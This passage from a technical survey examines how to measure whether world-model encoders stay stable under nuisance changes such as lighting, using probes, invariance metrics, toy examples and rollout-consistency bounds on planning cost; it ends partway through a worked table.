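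The average and worst-case scores can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, Shi and colleagues measured how much the agent's own motion affects the part of the state meant to represent traffic. With LeWM as the encoder, their training method reduced the NOR of this part by about two thirds, from 30.6 to 10.7. Group-IRS rose only from 0.185 to 0.196, so the most disruptive agent trajectories still moved the state almost as much as before, relative to its overall spread. The NOR is probably so high because the camera follows the agent's car from above, so every movement of the car shifts the whole image.

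Even IRS averages over true states, so it is not a strict worst-case measure. Suppose a test combines four agent trajectories with four backgrounds, and 15 of the 16 combinations give the same internal state, while the last gives a state at distance D from the others. The NOR is 1, because changing the background moves the state as much on average as changing the agent's trajectory. Group-IRS is 0.8, which suggests good stability, even though one background moves the state by D, the largest distance in the test. The score is this high because the deviation is zero for three of the four agent trajectories, which lowers the average. The largest deviation itself is a better measure for anyone who needs a guarantee about rare failures.

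### Nuisance probes

A nuisance probe predicts the nuisance, instead of the true state, from the frozen internal state. The tester compares the probe's accuracy on new inputs with chance. Lower accuracy means the probe has found less nuisance information.

Probes and distances can give different results, because a probe can amplify a small signal. The state (s, 0.003n) moves by only 0.003 when the lamp switches, but a probe can multiply the second number by a thousand and read the lamp perfectly. Ericsson and Gouk's results suggest that a real encoder's state can also record a colour while barely changing direction when that colour changes. One of their encoders was trained to match copies of an image with altered colours and blur. Its states for photographs and for versions with a different hue had a cosine similarity of 0.99. On a separate set of computer-rendered scenes, a flexible regression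 model using the same encoder's states explained 88 percent of the variance in background colour and 22 percent of the variance in spotlight colour. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different images.

Table: scores of the four toy encoders, with the lamp and the block independent.

| Internal state | Sensitivity relative to random inputs | NOR | IRS | Nuisance probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
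| s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| (s, 3n) | 0.84 | 3 | 0.05 | 100% |
| a constant | undefined (0/0) | undefined (0/0) | undefined (0/0) | 50% |
| n | 1 | infinite | 0 | 100% |

The nuisance probe gives the useful encoder s and the empty constant encoder the same score. It also can't distinguish (s, 3n), which contains the block's position, from n, which doesn't. NOR gives a different result for each of the four encoders, but only if the tester reports the undefined case as undefined. Shi and colleagues mark a zero denominator as invalid. Software that replaces 0/0 with 0 would give the constant encoder a perfect score.

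A probe can score at chance even when the internal state depends on the nuisance. If the best possible probe scored exactly at chance on equally likely classes, the state would be independent of the nuisance, but the probe actually trained may be too simple or have had too little data. Some methods also train the encoder to make a nuisance classifier fail, and the encoder may learn to do this for that one classifier without removing the information. *Constrained latent state modeling* therefore trains a new classifier after the encoder is finished.

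That work tests the approach on a simulated point moving in a box, observed through 12 sensor readings. The nuisance variable is sensor calibration, which comes from one of four equally likely conditions, so a random guess at the condition is right 25 percent of the time. Each condition covers a range of scales, offsets and biases. A probe that predicts only the condition could do no better than chance even if the state still recorded calibration differences within each range.

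Nuisance information can also be readable only in combination with the true state. For example, an encoder might output 1 if the lamp is on and the block is on the left, or if the lamp is off and the block is on the right, and 0 otherwise. No probe can predict the lamp's setting from this output alone better than chance, since an output of 1 is equally likely with the lamp on or off. But someone who also knows the block's position can work out the lamp's setting every time. The output changes across every test pair, so the encoder is completely unstable even though the probe scores at chance.

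To check for nuisance information that an ordinary probe misses, *Constrained latent state modeling* gives a second probe both the internal state and the true state. It also trains a control probe on the true state alone, to measure how well the nuisance can be predicted without the encoder. In the example, the control probe scores 50 percent and the combined probe scores 100 percent, so the internal state contains information about the nuisance that the ordinary probe missed.

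The same work cautions that the two observations in each of its pairs differ in random measurement noise as well as calibration, so the distance between their states is not due to calibration alone. A tester can estimate how much of the distance comes from noise by making extra pairs with the same calibration and fresh noise.

### When the nuisance and the true state are correlated

The control probe is essential when the nuisance and the true state are correlated in the data. In the earlier example, the lamp's setting matches the block's position in 90 percent of the frames. The encoder that outputs only s is perfectly stable, but a nuisance probe trained on its output would still predict the lamp's setting with 90 percent accuracy, using only the block's position.

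Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask what a pattern of brain activity represents. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a brain response to ripe apples, in a variety where ripe apples tend to be red. A response to ripeness will then carry information about colour too, even if colour has no influence of its own. Their definition of invariance therefore asks what the nuisance explains once the true state is known. Writing z for the response, or here the internal state, it is:

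invariance = 1 − I(n; z | s) / H(z | s)

H(z | s) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about z that remains for someone who knows s. I(n; z | s) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears when they also learn the nuisance n. The result is 1 if learning n removes none of the uncertainty and 0 if it removes all of it.

This formula needs some care with a world model. Brain responses are noisy, so some uncertainty about z nearly always remains once s is known. An encoder is usually a fixed function, and for the toy encoder that outputs s, no uncertainty remains, so the formula gives 0/0 for the encoder that should score 1. It gives 0 for both (s, 3n) and (s, 0.003n), because the lamp accounts for all the variation in z that s does not, however small the movement. Pohl and colleagues note that dividing by an entropy is difficult for continuous variables, which have no simple measure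 of total variability.

Using the numerator alone avoids the division by an entropy, although it still gives (s, 3n) and (s, 0.003n) the same value. It also has a direct link to the probes:

I(n; z | s) = H(n | s) − H(n | s, z)

The first term is the uncertainty about the lamp when only the block's position is known, and the second is the uncertainty when the internal state is also known. A tester can estimate them from the control probe and the combined probe, if both probes output probabilities and the tester scores them by average log loss instead of accuracy. With the 90 percent correlation, H(n | s) is 0.47 bits. The encoder s leaves the uncertainty at 0.47 bits, so the difference is 0 and the encoder counts as invariant. The encoder (s, 3n) reduces the uncertainty to 0, so the difference is 0.47 bits, which is all the information about the lamp that the block's position does not already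 provide.

Distances within test pairs need no such correction, because both inputs in a pair have the same true state. This is a strong reason to use test pairs wherever a simulator or an altered recording can provide them, and to use probes mainly for data in which nobody controlled the nuisance.

### Strong probes and fine-tuning

The way a tester reads the internal state can distort the result. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied this with networks that had learned to predict physical simulations. They compared a linear probe on the frozen states with methods that add capacity or retrain parts of the network, using each to recover physical quantities such as the total internal energy of a gas.

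The networks had not learned to predict a simulated supernova well, and in that case the error fell as the test retrained more of the network. A small neural-network probe on the frozen states had an average error of 126 percent. Retraining the last layer reduced the error to 65 percent, and retraining the whole network reduced it to 18 percent, though the uncertainty on that last figure was just as large. Someone who saw only the 18 percent might conclude that the original network had captured the energy.

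Retraining can also destroy information that the internal state held. For planets in orbit, the linear probe recovered the gravitational force from the frozen states with a correlation above 0.9 on unfamiliar cases, but the correlation after retraining was about 0.05. Internò and colleagues found that the retrained network had dropped quantities that vary over time, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

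Fine-tuning is unsuitable for measuring stability because it replaces the encoder under test with a different one. A strong probe on a frozen encoder leaves the states unchanged, but it may compute an answer that the encoder never made explicit. Internò and colleagues conclude that simple probes are more accurate, and their results support this when the question is whether a model has worked out a physical quantity. But to show that a nuisance such as the lamp is absent from the state, a tester needs the strongest probe available, because a linear probe may miss it. If the strong probe detects the lamp, the distance between states across test pairs shows whether the lamp moves the state far enough to affect a planner.

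## Does accuracy already guarantee stability?

A world model that inferred the true state correctly from every possible input would infer the same state for both inputs of every test pair, so a stability test would be redundant. But ordinary accuracy tests cover only the inputs in a test collection, and they score a forecast or a probe's reading rather than the whole internal state, so a model can pass them and still respond to the nuisance.

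### Sufficient states and minimal states

An internal state is sufficient if it keeps everything in the past observations that helps to predict the future. *Constrained latent state modeling* writes the condition like this:

p(x_{t+1:T} | z_t) = p(x_{t+1:T} | x_{1:t})

The left-hand side is the forecast of all later observations from the internal state alone, and the right-hand side is the best forecast of them from the full history. The condition sets a minimum but no maximum for what the state contains, so a state that stored a copy of the entire history would satisfy it.

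The condition also depends on what the model has to predict. Both s and (s, 3n) from the toy example are sufficient for predicting the block's future position. If the lamp tends to stay on or off, only (s, 3n) is sufficient for predicting future pictures, because the lamp's present setting helps predict how the next picture will look.

A minimal sufficient state contains as little information about the input as sufficiency allows. Achille and Soatto proved that minimality brings invariance, under three assumptions. The nuisance n is independent of the task y, the state is sufficient for y, and the encoder has no access to the nuisance except through the input x. Then:

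I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

Because the encoder's only input is x, the state z can't hold more information about y and n together than it holds about x, so I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n). The right-hand side equals I(z; n) + I(z; y | n). Because y and n are independent, the second term is at least I(z; y), which equals I(x; y) for a sufficient state. Rearranging gives I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

In the toy example, the block and the lamp each account for one bit. The state (s, 3n) holds two bits about the input, one more than the task needs, and the inequality allows the extra bit to describe the lamp. The state s holds only the one bit the task needs, so it cannot also describe the lamp.

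The independence assumption matters. If the lamp matches the block's position in 90 percent of frames, the state s is still minimal, but it holds 0.53 bits about the lamp, where the inequality would allow none. Splitting I(z; s, n) in the other order gives a version that doesn't need independence:

I(z; n | s) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; s)

A state that is sufficient and minimal for the block's position therefore contains no information about the lamp beyond what can be inferred from the position. For a fixed encoder in the toy example, this means the state is perfectly stable on every combination of block and lamp in the data.

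Accuracy guarantees stability only when the state is also minimal, and few world models train for minimality directly. LeWM's loss has no term for it. Its SIGReg penalty pushes the 192-number state to vary equally in every direction, although the positions in Push-T can be described with far fewer numbers.

### What reconstruction and latent prediction reward

Training by reconstruction works against minimality. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, divides each observation into a signal s and a nuisance n and splits the reconstruction objective in two:

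log p(s, n | z) = log p(s | z) + log p(n | s, z)

When the signal does not reveal the nuisance, the second term improves only if the internal state reveals it. A state that drops the nuisance therefore scores worse than one that keeps it.

In latent prediction, the model predicts a future internal state. Huang assumes that once the signal is known, the current nuisance doesn't improve this prediction. A state containing only the signal, s, then achieves exactly the same loss as one that also contains the nuisance, (s, n), so latent prediction allows an encoder to drop the nuisance but doesn't train it to.

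The assumption is safe for static that is new in every frame, but not for a lamp that stays on. In Huang's model, as in many JEPAs, the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. If the encoder records the lamp, the target does too, and the lamp's current setting then helps predict the target. In pixel prediction, no state can predict static that is new in every frame, so the static adds the same error whatever the state encodes. Huang argues that predicting the next picture forces a model to encode noise, but that pressure comes from nuisances that persist across frames.

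Huang's experiment uses a distractor that persists. Four signal variables and four distractor variables are mixed into 20 observation channels, and each of five small linear models must compress those channels into four numbers. The distractor's strength ranges from 0 to 8. At strength 8, a linear probe on the model trained by reconstruction explained 50 percent of the variance in the signal and 62 percent of the variance in the distractor. For a plain JEPA, the figures were 93 and 18 percent. The JEPA's state contained almost no trace of the distractor at strength 4, so its resistance weakened as the distractor grew stronger. This conflicts with Huang's claim that such models ignore noise of any size.

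Each distractor value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise, so it is partly predictable, but the signal is more predictable. With room for only four numbers, the JEPA mostly kept the more predictable variables, which in this experiment were also the relevant ones. In a room with static wallpaper and a moving block, the irrelevant wallpaper would be easier to predict than the block.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, found both problems in larger models. Their NoisyShape environment has no rewards and shows a geometric shape in front of random video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the shape's type, size and colour, while its position jumps at random at every step and so predicts nothing. They trained probes on DreamerV3's internal state immediately after it encoded a picture, and again after 15 steps of rollout without new pictures. After encoding, the probe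 recovered the position almost without error, as expected from the reconstruction argument. Over the 15 steps, the state lost information about the shape's type, although the actions determine it completely.

Zhang and colleagues' StarWM reconstructs the scene in two streams and passes only one to the predictor. An attention module selects which regions enter that stream. Over the 15 steps, StarWM kept the shape's type, size and colour almost perfectly but discarded most of the information about its position. When the shape instead moved along a predictable path, StarWM kept its position as well, so it could still represent location.

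The choice of regions relies partly on a training signal that favors features that stay similar between consecutive frames and differ from those of other episodes. In one test, the scene contained an object that stayed still throughout each episode. A probe on StarWM explained 80 percent of the variance in that object's position when the background was random frames, and 13 percent when it was a continuous video. The video also stayed consistent from frame to frame, and it displaced the object in the model's state. On Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a fixed target, the agent's score fell from 690 with random frames to 391 with continuous video. Adding a reward signal to the attention module raised the continuous-video score to 789. These are averages over three runs.

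### When latent prediction recovers the true state

Two recent theorems give conditions under which latent prediction finds the true state. They give less reassurance about nuisances than readers often take from them.

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, start from a puzzle. A random push to the block and a flicker in the picture both make the next frame harder to predict, so how could a model keep one and ignore the other? Their answer is that earlier frames narrow down where the block can be, but contain no information about the flicker. They call a nuisance private if, once the signal is known, it is independent of the context c from which the model predicts:

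n ⊥ c | s

For the most common kind of model, they also assume that the signal varies around its predicted value with fixed normal noise, that the contexts are varied enough to involve every part of the signal, and that training reaches the best possible value of an objective combining prediction with a penalty against collapse. This last assumption is the strongest, because it requires the observations and the internal state to preserve all the predictable information. The signal is then a linear function of the internal state plus a constant:

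s = Az + b

If the state has exactly as many numbers as the signal, the matrix A is invertible and the state cannot also hold the nuisance. If the state is larger, the nuisance may fill the part that the signal doesn't use, and Mikulasch and Zenke point out that nothing forces the model to discard it. For example, the state (s, 3n), which misled the planner despite its perfect probe score, satisfies the equation because A can multiply 3n by zero.

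Their simulations mixed 5 to 20 signal variables with 15 nuisance variables, redrawn at every step, into 100 observation channels. With two of the four penalties against collapse, a linear readout of the state explained at least 98 percent of the variance in the signal for every number of signal variables tested. With the worst penalty, it explained 83 percent for 5 signal variables but only 44 percent for 20. So even if the theorem is valid, recovering the signal depends on how well training approximates the ideal objective.

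A lamp that stays on is not private, because earlier frames reveal its setting. Under the theorem, such a lamp can only count as part of the signal.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, reach a similar result for LeJEPA, the training method that introduced the SIGReg penalty. They describe the world by independent variables v, each with a normal distribution, which change between two views like this:

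v′ = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) · η

Here η is new random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The encoder has to place the two views as close together as possible while its outputs keep a normal distribution with equal width in every direction. Klindt and colleagues prove that every best solution has the form z = Qv, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A linear function of v has a correlation of ρ between views, but a quadratic one has only ρ², a cubic one ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Any nonlinear distortion of the true variables therefore moves the two views further apart. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within their class of worlds, the guarantee holds only if the variables have a normal distribution.

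Klindt and colleagues count colour and lighting among these variables, so their theorem guarantees that the internal state includes lighting. A rotation preserves distances and all the variables have the same spread, so a typical change in lighting moves the state as far as a typical change in any one coordinate of the block. An encoder can therefore be perfect by the theorem's standard and still fail a stability test.

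That instability may be harmless. Another theorem in the same work shows that planning in the learned state gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, for any objective that rotation does not affect. As with the lamp, lighting that no action can change adds the same amount to the score of all plans, so it does not change their ranking.

The result is worse if some variables change more slowly than others, a case the theorem excludes by assuming the same ρ for all of them. Suppose the room's brightness has ρ = 0.99, the block's position has ρ = 0.9, and the state has room for two numbers. A quadratic function of brightness keeps a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, which is still higher than the block's. If the outputs only have to be uncorrelated and equally spread, the best encoder stores brightness twice, once directly and once in quadratic form, and drops the block. Requiring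 a full normal distribution would rule out this solution, but the block is lost here for the same reason the motionless object is lost in StarWM, which is that both objectives reward whatever stays the same.

### When the nuisance helps to predict the target

When the nuisance is correlated with the true state, making the internal state more invariant to the nuisance can directly make it less useful. The severity of this trade-off depends on the definition of invariance.

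*Constrained latent state modeling* defines ideal invariance as statistical independence, so that the internal state contains no information about the nuisance. When the lamp matches the block's position in 90 percent of frames, the encoder that outputs s doesn't satisfy this definition, because the block's position predicts the lamp. To satisfy it, the encoder has to output "right" equally often whether the lamp is on or off. But the block is on the right in 90 percent of the frames with the lamp on and in 10 percent of those with the lamp off. If the encoder outputs "right" half the time in each group, it is wrong at least 40 percent of the time in each. Choosing another proportion doesn't help, because any gain in accuracy in one group lowers accuracy in the other by at least as much. No encoder that satisfies the definition can locate the block with more than 60 percent accuracy.

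Stability across test pairs is a much weaker requirement than making a nuisance probe fail. The encoder s passes the pair test perfectly and keeps its 100 percent accuracy. Training an encoder until a nuisance probe fails can therefore destroy useful information that the encoder could keep and still pass the pair test.

Accuracy and stability conflict again when the picture is ambiguous. Suppose the camera is so blurred that it shows the correct side only 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the lamp. An encoder that ignores the lamp can be right at most 80 percent of the time. One that follows the lamp is right 90 percent of the time, and when the camera and lamp disagree, the lamp is still the better guide. The most accurate encoder for these data is therefore unstable, and anyone choosing by accuracy on similar data would pick it. If someone then puts the lamp on a timer unrelated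 to the block, that encoder drops to 50 percent, while the stable one stays at 80.

### Two hundred weightings of the same objectives

The benchmark in *Constrained latent state modeling* avoids both complications, since the nuisance is independent of the true state and the observations are nearly complete. Accuracy and stability still conflict in this benchmark.

The benchmark uses the same simulated point mass in a box as before. The true state is the mass's position and velocity, and the nuisance is the sensor calibration. Of the 12 noisy channels, two measure the position with a scale and an offset that depend on the calibration, three measure only sensor biases, and one is constant. The other six, two velocities and four mathematical functions of the position, do not depend on the calibration. Without noise, these six are enough to work out the true state almost everywhere. The calibration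 stays fixed during each 50-step trajectory and changes between trajectories, so it is a persistent nuisance like the lamp.

Each model's internal state is four numbers. Training combines six objectives: predicting future observations, reconstructing the current one, making the next internal state predictable, keeping the numbers small, keeping them varied and uncorrelated, and preventing a classifier from identifying the calibration. The study trained models with 200 weightings of these objectives, each from five random starting points, and measured prediction error on the 12 raw channels five steps ahead.

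Table: selected models from the benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Raw prediction error | Variance in true state explained by a linear probe | Relative shift across test pairs | Nuisance probe (chance is 25%) | Nuisance probe also given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P26 | 0.0139 | 78% | 0.715 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| P29 | 0.0931 | 85% | 0.018 | 27.2% | 52.6% |
| P34 | 0.437 | 79% | 0.009 | 28.4% | 34.6% |
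| Next-state objective only | 0.427 | 9% | 1.80 | 51.1% | 80.7% |

P26 has the lowest raw prediction error of the selected models, but the calibration can be identified from its state almost every time. P29's error is nearly seven times as large, though its state hardly changes across test pairs. Someone choosing by prediction error would pick P26. However, P29 is also more accurate if accuracy is measured by how well a linear probe recovers the true state.

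A calculation explains most of the gap in prediction error. Suppose a bias channel reads +1 in half of the trajectories and −1 in the other half. A state that records the bias can predict the channel perfectly, but a state with no information about it can do no better than predict the average, 0, which gives a squared error of 1. For the benchmark's calibration ranges, the study calculated that this unavoidable error averages about 0.088 over all 12 channels, or 0.089 with measurement noise. P29's error is 0.0931, close to the lowest that any invariant state could achieve. Its extra error comes almost entirely from not knowing the calibration, so it is a poor measure of how well P29 follows the point mass.

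A model with a raw error clearly below the 0.088 floor must have kept some information about the calibration, even if its nuisance probe scores low. P2, another selected model, has an error of 0.0823. Its nuisance probe reaches only 31 percent, but a combined probe that also receives the true state reaches 76 percent. An error above the floor, however, doesn't show that a model has discarded this information. P29's combined probe still reaches 53 percent, well above chance, so even this model is not fully invariant.

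The conflict came from the choice of prediction target. In a control experiment, the models still received all 12 channels but had to reconstruct and predict only the six that do not depend on the calibration. The encoder then dropped the calibration information, even though no objective penalized keeping it. The nuisance probe fell to 25.8 percent, almost exactly chance, while a nonlinear probe still explained 95 percent of the variance in the true state five steps ahead.

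This remedy requires someone to know which channels carry the nuisance. In a camera image, the same pixels show both the block and the light falling on it, so nobody can just leave out the affected channels. Predicting internal states instead of pixels is an attempt to learn a cleaner target, but the encoder that supplies the target may also record the nuisance.

The last row of the table shows how a learned target can fail. The model trained only to make its next internal state predictable had the lowest one-step error between internal states of all the selected models, at 0.000008. Yet its state contained very little about the point mass and moved more across test pairs than any other model's. The benchmark is deliberately simple, and according to the study, the same figures should not be expected in real systems. But one counterexample is enough to show that low prediction error does not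 guarantee stability.

### Is accuracy on changed inputs test enough?

One could reply that this only shows the need for better accuracy tests. If the concern is a new lamp, for example, one could measure accuracy with the lamp on and off.

This works when the errors are small. If a prediction is within a distance ε of the truth on both inputs, the two predictions can't be more than 2ε apart. Within that limit, accuracy leaves the disagreement open. Suppose the true value is 0 and a model predicts +1 on the original input and −1 on the changed one. The errors are the same size, so the model appears equally accurate in both conditions, but its predictions are 2 apart. Another model that predicts +1 both times has the same errors and no disagreement at all. For a true value y, two predictions p and p′, and their midpoint m, the average squared error is:

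error = (m − y)² + (p − p′)² / 4

The first model's error comes entirely from the second term, which measures disagreement, while the second model's error comes entirely from the first term. An accuracy score gives only the sum of the two terms.

The choice of accuracy measure also matters. In the point-mass benchmark's test with calibrations beyond the training range, P26's raw prediction error rose to 0.076 and P29's to 0.583, so P26 still looked far better. But a linear probe for the true state reversed the order, explaining 71 percent of the variance for P26 and 83 percent for P29. Prediction error has a further problem in a JEPA because the encoder also produces the target, so the target can move along with the forecast.

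Measuring accuracy against the true state avoids these problems, but unlike a stability test, it requires labels for that state.

Disagreement between predictions may be harmless, which is a good argument in favour of accuracy. If a robot turns left for any value below 5, predictions of +1 and −1 lead to the same turn. If the nuisance is sensor noise that varies from frame to frame, predictions that alternate between +1 and −1 average out to the correct value. The less stable model is then better than the perfectly stable one, which always predicts +1 and stays wrong.

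The errors average out only if the nuisance keeps changing. A lamp that stays on for the whole task produces the same error at every step, so the errors don't cancel. Disagreement is also harmful when it is large enough to change which of two actions looks better. Neither the size of the disagreement nor the size of the prediction error is therefore enough to determine whether the disagreement matters.

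### Low prediction error and poor plans

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how prediction error affects the choice between plans, and tests the assumption that a model with lower error will plan better. Its experiments do not measure stability, because they vary the actions rather than a nuisance.

From one simulator state, they run many candidate plans and compare each predicted final state with the encoding of what really happened. They then split the error in the same way as in the example of +1 and −1. One part, the centre error, is a shift that all the predictions share. The other, the response error, consists of mistakes about how the plans differ:

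average error = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

Here p_j is the predicted final state for plan j, z_j is the encoding of the real final state, and the bars mark averages over all plans.

A small example shows why the split matters. The goal is at 0, plan A really ends at 1 and plan B at 2. A model that predicts 4 and 5 has a squared error of 9 for each plan but correctly ranks A first, while a model that predicts 2 and 1 has a squared error of 1 for each and picks B. A shared shift can also change the ranking. A model that predicts −2 and −1 has the same centre error as the first model but picks B, because the shift has carried both predictions past the goal. The effect of a shared shift, including one caused by a lamp, depends on its direction relative to the differences between plans.

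Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model, including DreamerV3 and DINO-WM, on four simulated tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 plans from each. The centre error was larger than the response error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the real outcomes to correct one error at a time, which is possible only in a simulator. In 6 of those 14 combinations, correcting the response error led to better rankings and better choices of plan than correcting the centre error, even though it left more total error. They found no clear evidence in any combination that correcting the centre error gave better rankings or choices. In a separate test with LeWM, however, correcting the centre error worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which error matters more.

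They also used LeWM to find where the ranking goes wrong. On Reacher, the ranking by predicted final states had a correlation of 0.464 with the true ranking. When they replaced the predictions with encodings of the real outcomes, the correlation rose to 0.975, so the predictor had lost necessary information that the encoder had kept. On Push-T, the correlation rose only from 0.193 to 0.631, so much of the problem was in the encoder or in how the planner measures distance. On Cube, a block-moving task, even the real outcomes gave a correlation near zero, so perfect prediction of the internal state would not have helped.

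In the most extreme case, a control removed the penalty that keeps LeWM's states spread out. Prediction error fell by a factor of around ten thousand, but the share of goals reached also fell on every task. When Min and colleagues trained LeWM's predictor further on Push-T with an ordinary squared-error loss, the predicted differences between plans 20 steps ahead shrank from 71 to 25 percent of their real size. When it is hard to predict in which direction two plans will differ, predicting a small difference is the safest way to keep squared error down. The further training also lowered planning success by 6.6 percentage points, though the experiment does not establish that the shrinkage caused the drop. Other training objectives improved some measures of the response error, but none clearly improved planning success over the ordinary loss.

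## What happens to a disturbance when the model predicts ahead?

Encoder distance measures how far apart two internal states are before the model predicts anything. A planner scores predicted states several steps later, and by then the predictor may have shrunk or enlarged the difference. Encoder distance can therefore understate or overstate how much a disturbance will destabilize the plan.

### One encoder distance, three outcomes

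Take a toy world model whose internal state is (p, v, n), with p for a block's position, v for its velocity and n for a lamp. Leaving actions aside, the predictor does this at each step:

p′ = p + v, v′ = v, n′ = n/2

Suppose a change in the lighting moves the encoder's output by 1. The distance between the two rollouts then depends on which part of the output changes. If only the position changes, the rollouts stay 1 apart. If only the lamp's number changes, the distance halves at every step and is 0.004 after eight steps. If only the velocity changes, the predicted positions move apart by another 1 at every step, and the rollouts are about 8 apart after eight steps.

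The predictor's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which one prediction step can multiply the distance between two states, so a starting difference of d is at most Lᵏ · d after k steps. With L = 0.8, eight steps shrink the difference to 17 percent of d or less. With L = 1.2, it can grow to 4.3 times d. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a related result for a predictor that makes a small error at every step. The accumulated error stays bounded if L is below 1, grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if L equals 1, and can grow geometrically if L is above 1.

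Such limits can be very loose. In the toy model, L is about 1.62, so the limit allows a difference to grow 47-fold in eight steps, but it can actually grow at most about 8-fold. Running the two rollouts and measuring the distance between them gives a much better estimate of the growth.

A disturbance can grow even when the predictor is perfect, because some physical systems magnify small differences. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* demonstrates this with CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The experiment used the simulator as a perfect predictor and added noise only to the encoder. It measured latent rollout consistency (LRC), which is how much of the variance in the encodings of the real future frames the rollout explains. As the noise increased, the 30-step LRC collapsed, although a probe could still read the true state well and the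 reward could stay high. The planner received a new observation after each action, which probably limited the harm from any single encoding error.

An and colleagues measured how disturbances grow in LeWM. They made 18 noisy versions of each of 128 recorded Push-T histories, then divided the largest shift among the noisy versions by the distance to the nearest other clean history. The median ratio rose from 1.41 at the encoder to 1.86 after eight predicted steps. For a LeWM trained on noisy images, it rose from 0.10 to 0.19. The shifts therefore grew relative to the distances between histories, even in the model that handled noise well. The ratio doesn't isolate the predictor's effect on the noise, because each history had its own actions, which also changed the distances between histories during the rollout.

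### Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency

To measure the effect directly, An and colleagues define Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency (ACPC). The name suggests that a high value is good, but ACPC is a distance, so lower is more stable. A tester computes it in four steps:

1. Take a recorded history of frames, h, and make a changed version, h′, for example by adding noise.
2. Encode both histories with the frozen encoder.
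3. Roll both internal states forward for H steps under the actions in the recording. Call the predicted states after k steps ẑ_k for the clean history and z̃_k for the changed one.
4. Measure the distance between the two predicted states at every step, and combine the distances:

ACPC = √( Σ α_k · ‖Π(ẑ_k) − Π(z̃_k)‖² ), summed over k = 1, …, H

The weights α_k add up to 1. The function Π converts a predicted state into the form the planner uses to measure distance from the goal. An and colleagues use equal weights and usually eight steps, the longest rollout for which every recording in their test had a complete real future.

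In the toy model, the eight-step ACPC is 1 if the lighting shifts the position, 5.1 if it shifts the velocity and 0.2 if it shifts the lamp's number. ACPC therefore differs across three disturbances that have the same encoder distance.

For faint random noise with standard deviation σ, there is also an approximate formula for the average squared shift in the rollout:

E‖ΔG‖² ≈ σ² · ‖J_G J_E‖²

J_E is a matrix that describes how strongly each number in the internal state responds to each pixel, and J_G describes how strongly the rollout responds to each number in the internal state. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries in their product. Because the matrices are multiplied, an encoder can respond strongly to noise and still have little effect on the rollout if the predictor shrinks the changes that the noise causes in the state.

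Computing ACPC requires neither the real future nor labels for the true state. A collapsed model, which represents different states the same way, would pass, so An and colleagues also check that different states stay apart.

### A limit on the change in prediction error

ACPC limits how much a disturbance can change the model's prediction error. Write F for the whole clean rollout as one long vector, with each predicted state multiplied by the square root of its weight. Write F̃ for the changed rollout and Y for the encodings of the frames that really followed, both arranged in the same way. The distance between F and F̃ is then the ACPC, and the two prediction errors are:

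e = ‖F − Y‖ and ẽ = ‖F̃ − Y‖

By the triangle inequality, going from F̃ to Y directly can't be longer than going through F:

ẽ ≤ ‖F̃ − F‖ + ‖F − Y‖ = ACPC + e

Swapping the two rollouts gives e ≤ ACPC + ẽ. Together, the two statements give the reverse triangle inequality:

|ẽ − e| ≤ ACPC

If the clean error is 5 and the ACPC is 2, the error from the changed input must lie between 3 and 7. The proof holds for any kind of disturbance and doesn't require the model to be smooth. It does require both errors to use the same Y, which is reasonable because the disturbance changes the picture but not the events that followed.

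The actual change is often much smaller than the limit. If the disturbance moves the forecast at a right angle to its existing error, the error in the example rises from 5 to √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4. The error can also stay the same, as with the forecasts of +1 and −1 for a true value of 0. If the clean forecast is perfect, e is 0 and the new error equals the ACPC. Instability therefore adds its full size to the error of an accurate model, but can add much less to the error of an inaccurate one.

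### A limit on the change in a plan's cost

A planner chooses among candidate plans by their predicted costs. For plan j, let x_j be the last state predicted from the clean input, x̃_j the last state predicted from the changed input, and g the encoding of the goal picture. The plan's cost is C_j = ‖x_j − g‖² with the clean input and C̃_j = ‖x̃_j − g‖² with the changed input. The distance between the two final states is r_j = ‖x_j − x̃_j‖.

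A difference of two squares equals the difference of the two numbers times their sum. By the reverse triangle inequality, the two distances from the goal differ by at most r_j. So:

|C̃_j − C_j| ≤ r_j · (‖x_j − g‖ + ‖x̃_j − g‖) = b_j

The limit b_j is larger for plans that end far from the goal, because the same shift changes a large squared distance more than a small one. This limit depends only on the final states, while ACPC covers the whole rollout. With equal weights over five steps, r_j is at most √5 (about 2.2) times the ACPC for that plan.

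Suppose plan w has the lowest cost from the clean input. In the worst case, the disturbance raises its cost by b_w and lowers a competitor's cost by b_j. The planner must therefore still choose w if, for every other plan j:

C_j − C_w > b_j + b_w

If the disturbance changes the choice, the new plan's cost under the clean forecast is at most b_w + b_j higher than the original plan's, where j is now the new choice.

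In this example, the internal state is two numbers, the goal is at (0, 0), and there are two plans. From the clean input, plan A ends at (1, 0) with a cost of 1, and plan B ends at (3, 0) with a cost of 9, so the gap in cost is 8.

| Effect of the disturbance | Final states of A and B | Costs of A and B | b_A + b_B | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final states move 0.5 towards each other | (1.5, 0) and (2.5, 0) | 2.25 and 6.25 | 4 | A, guaranteed |
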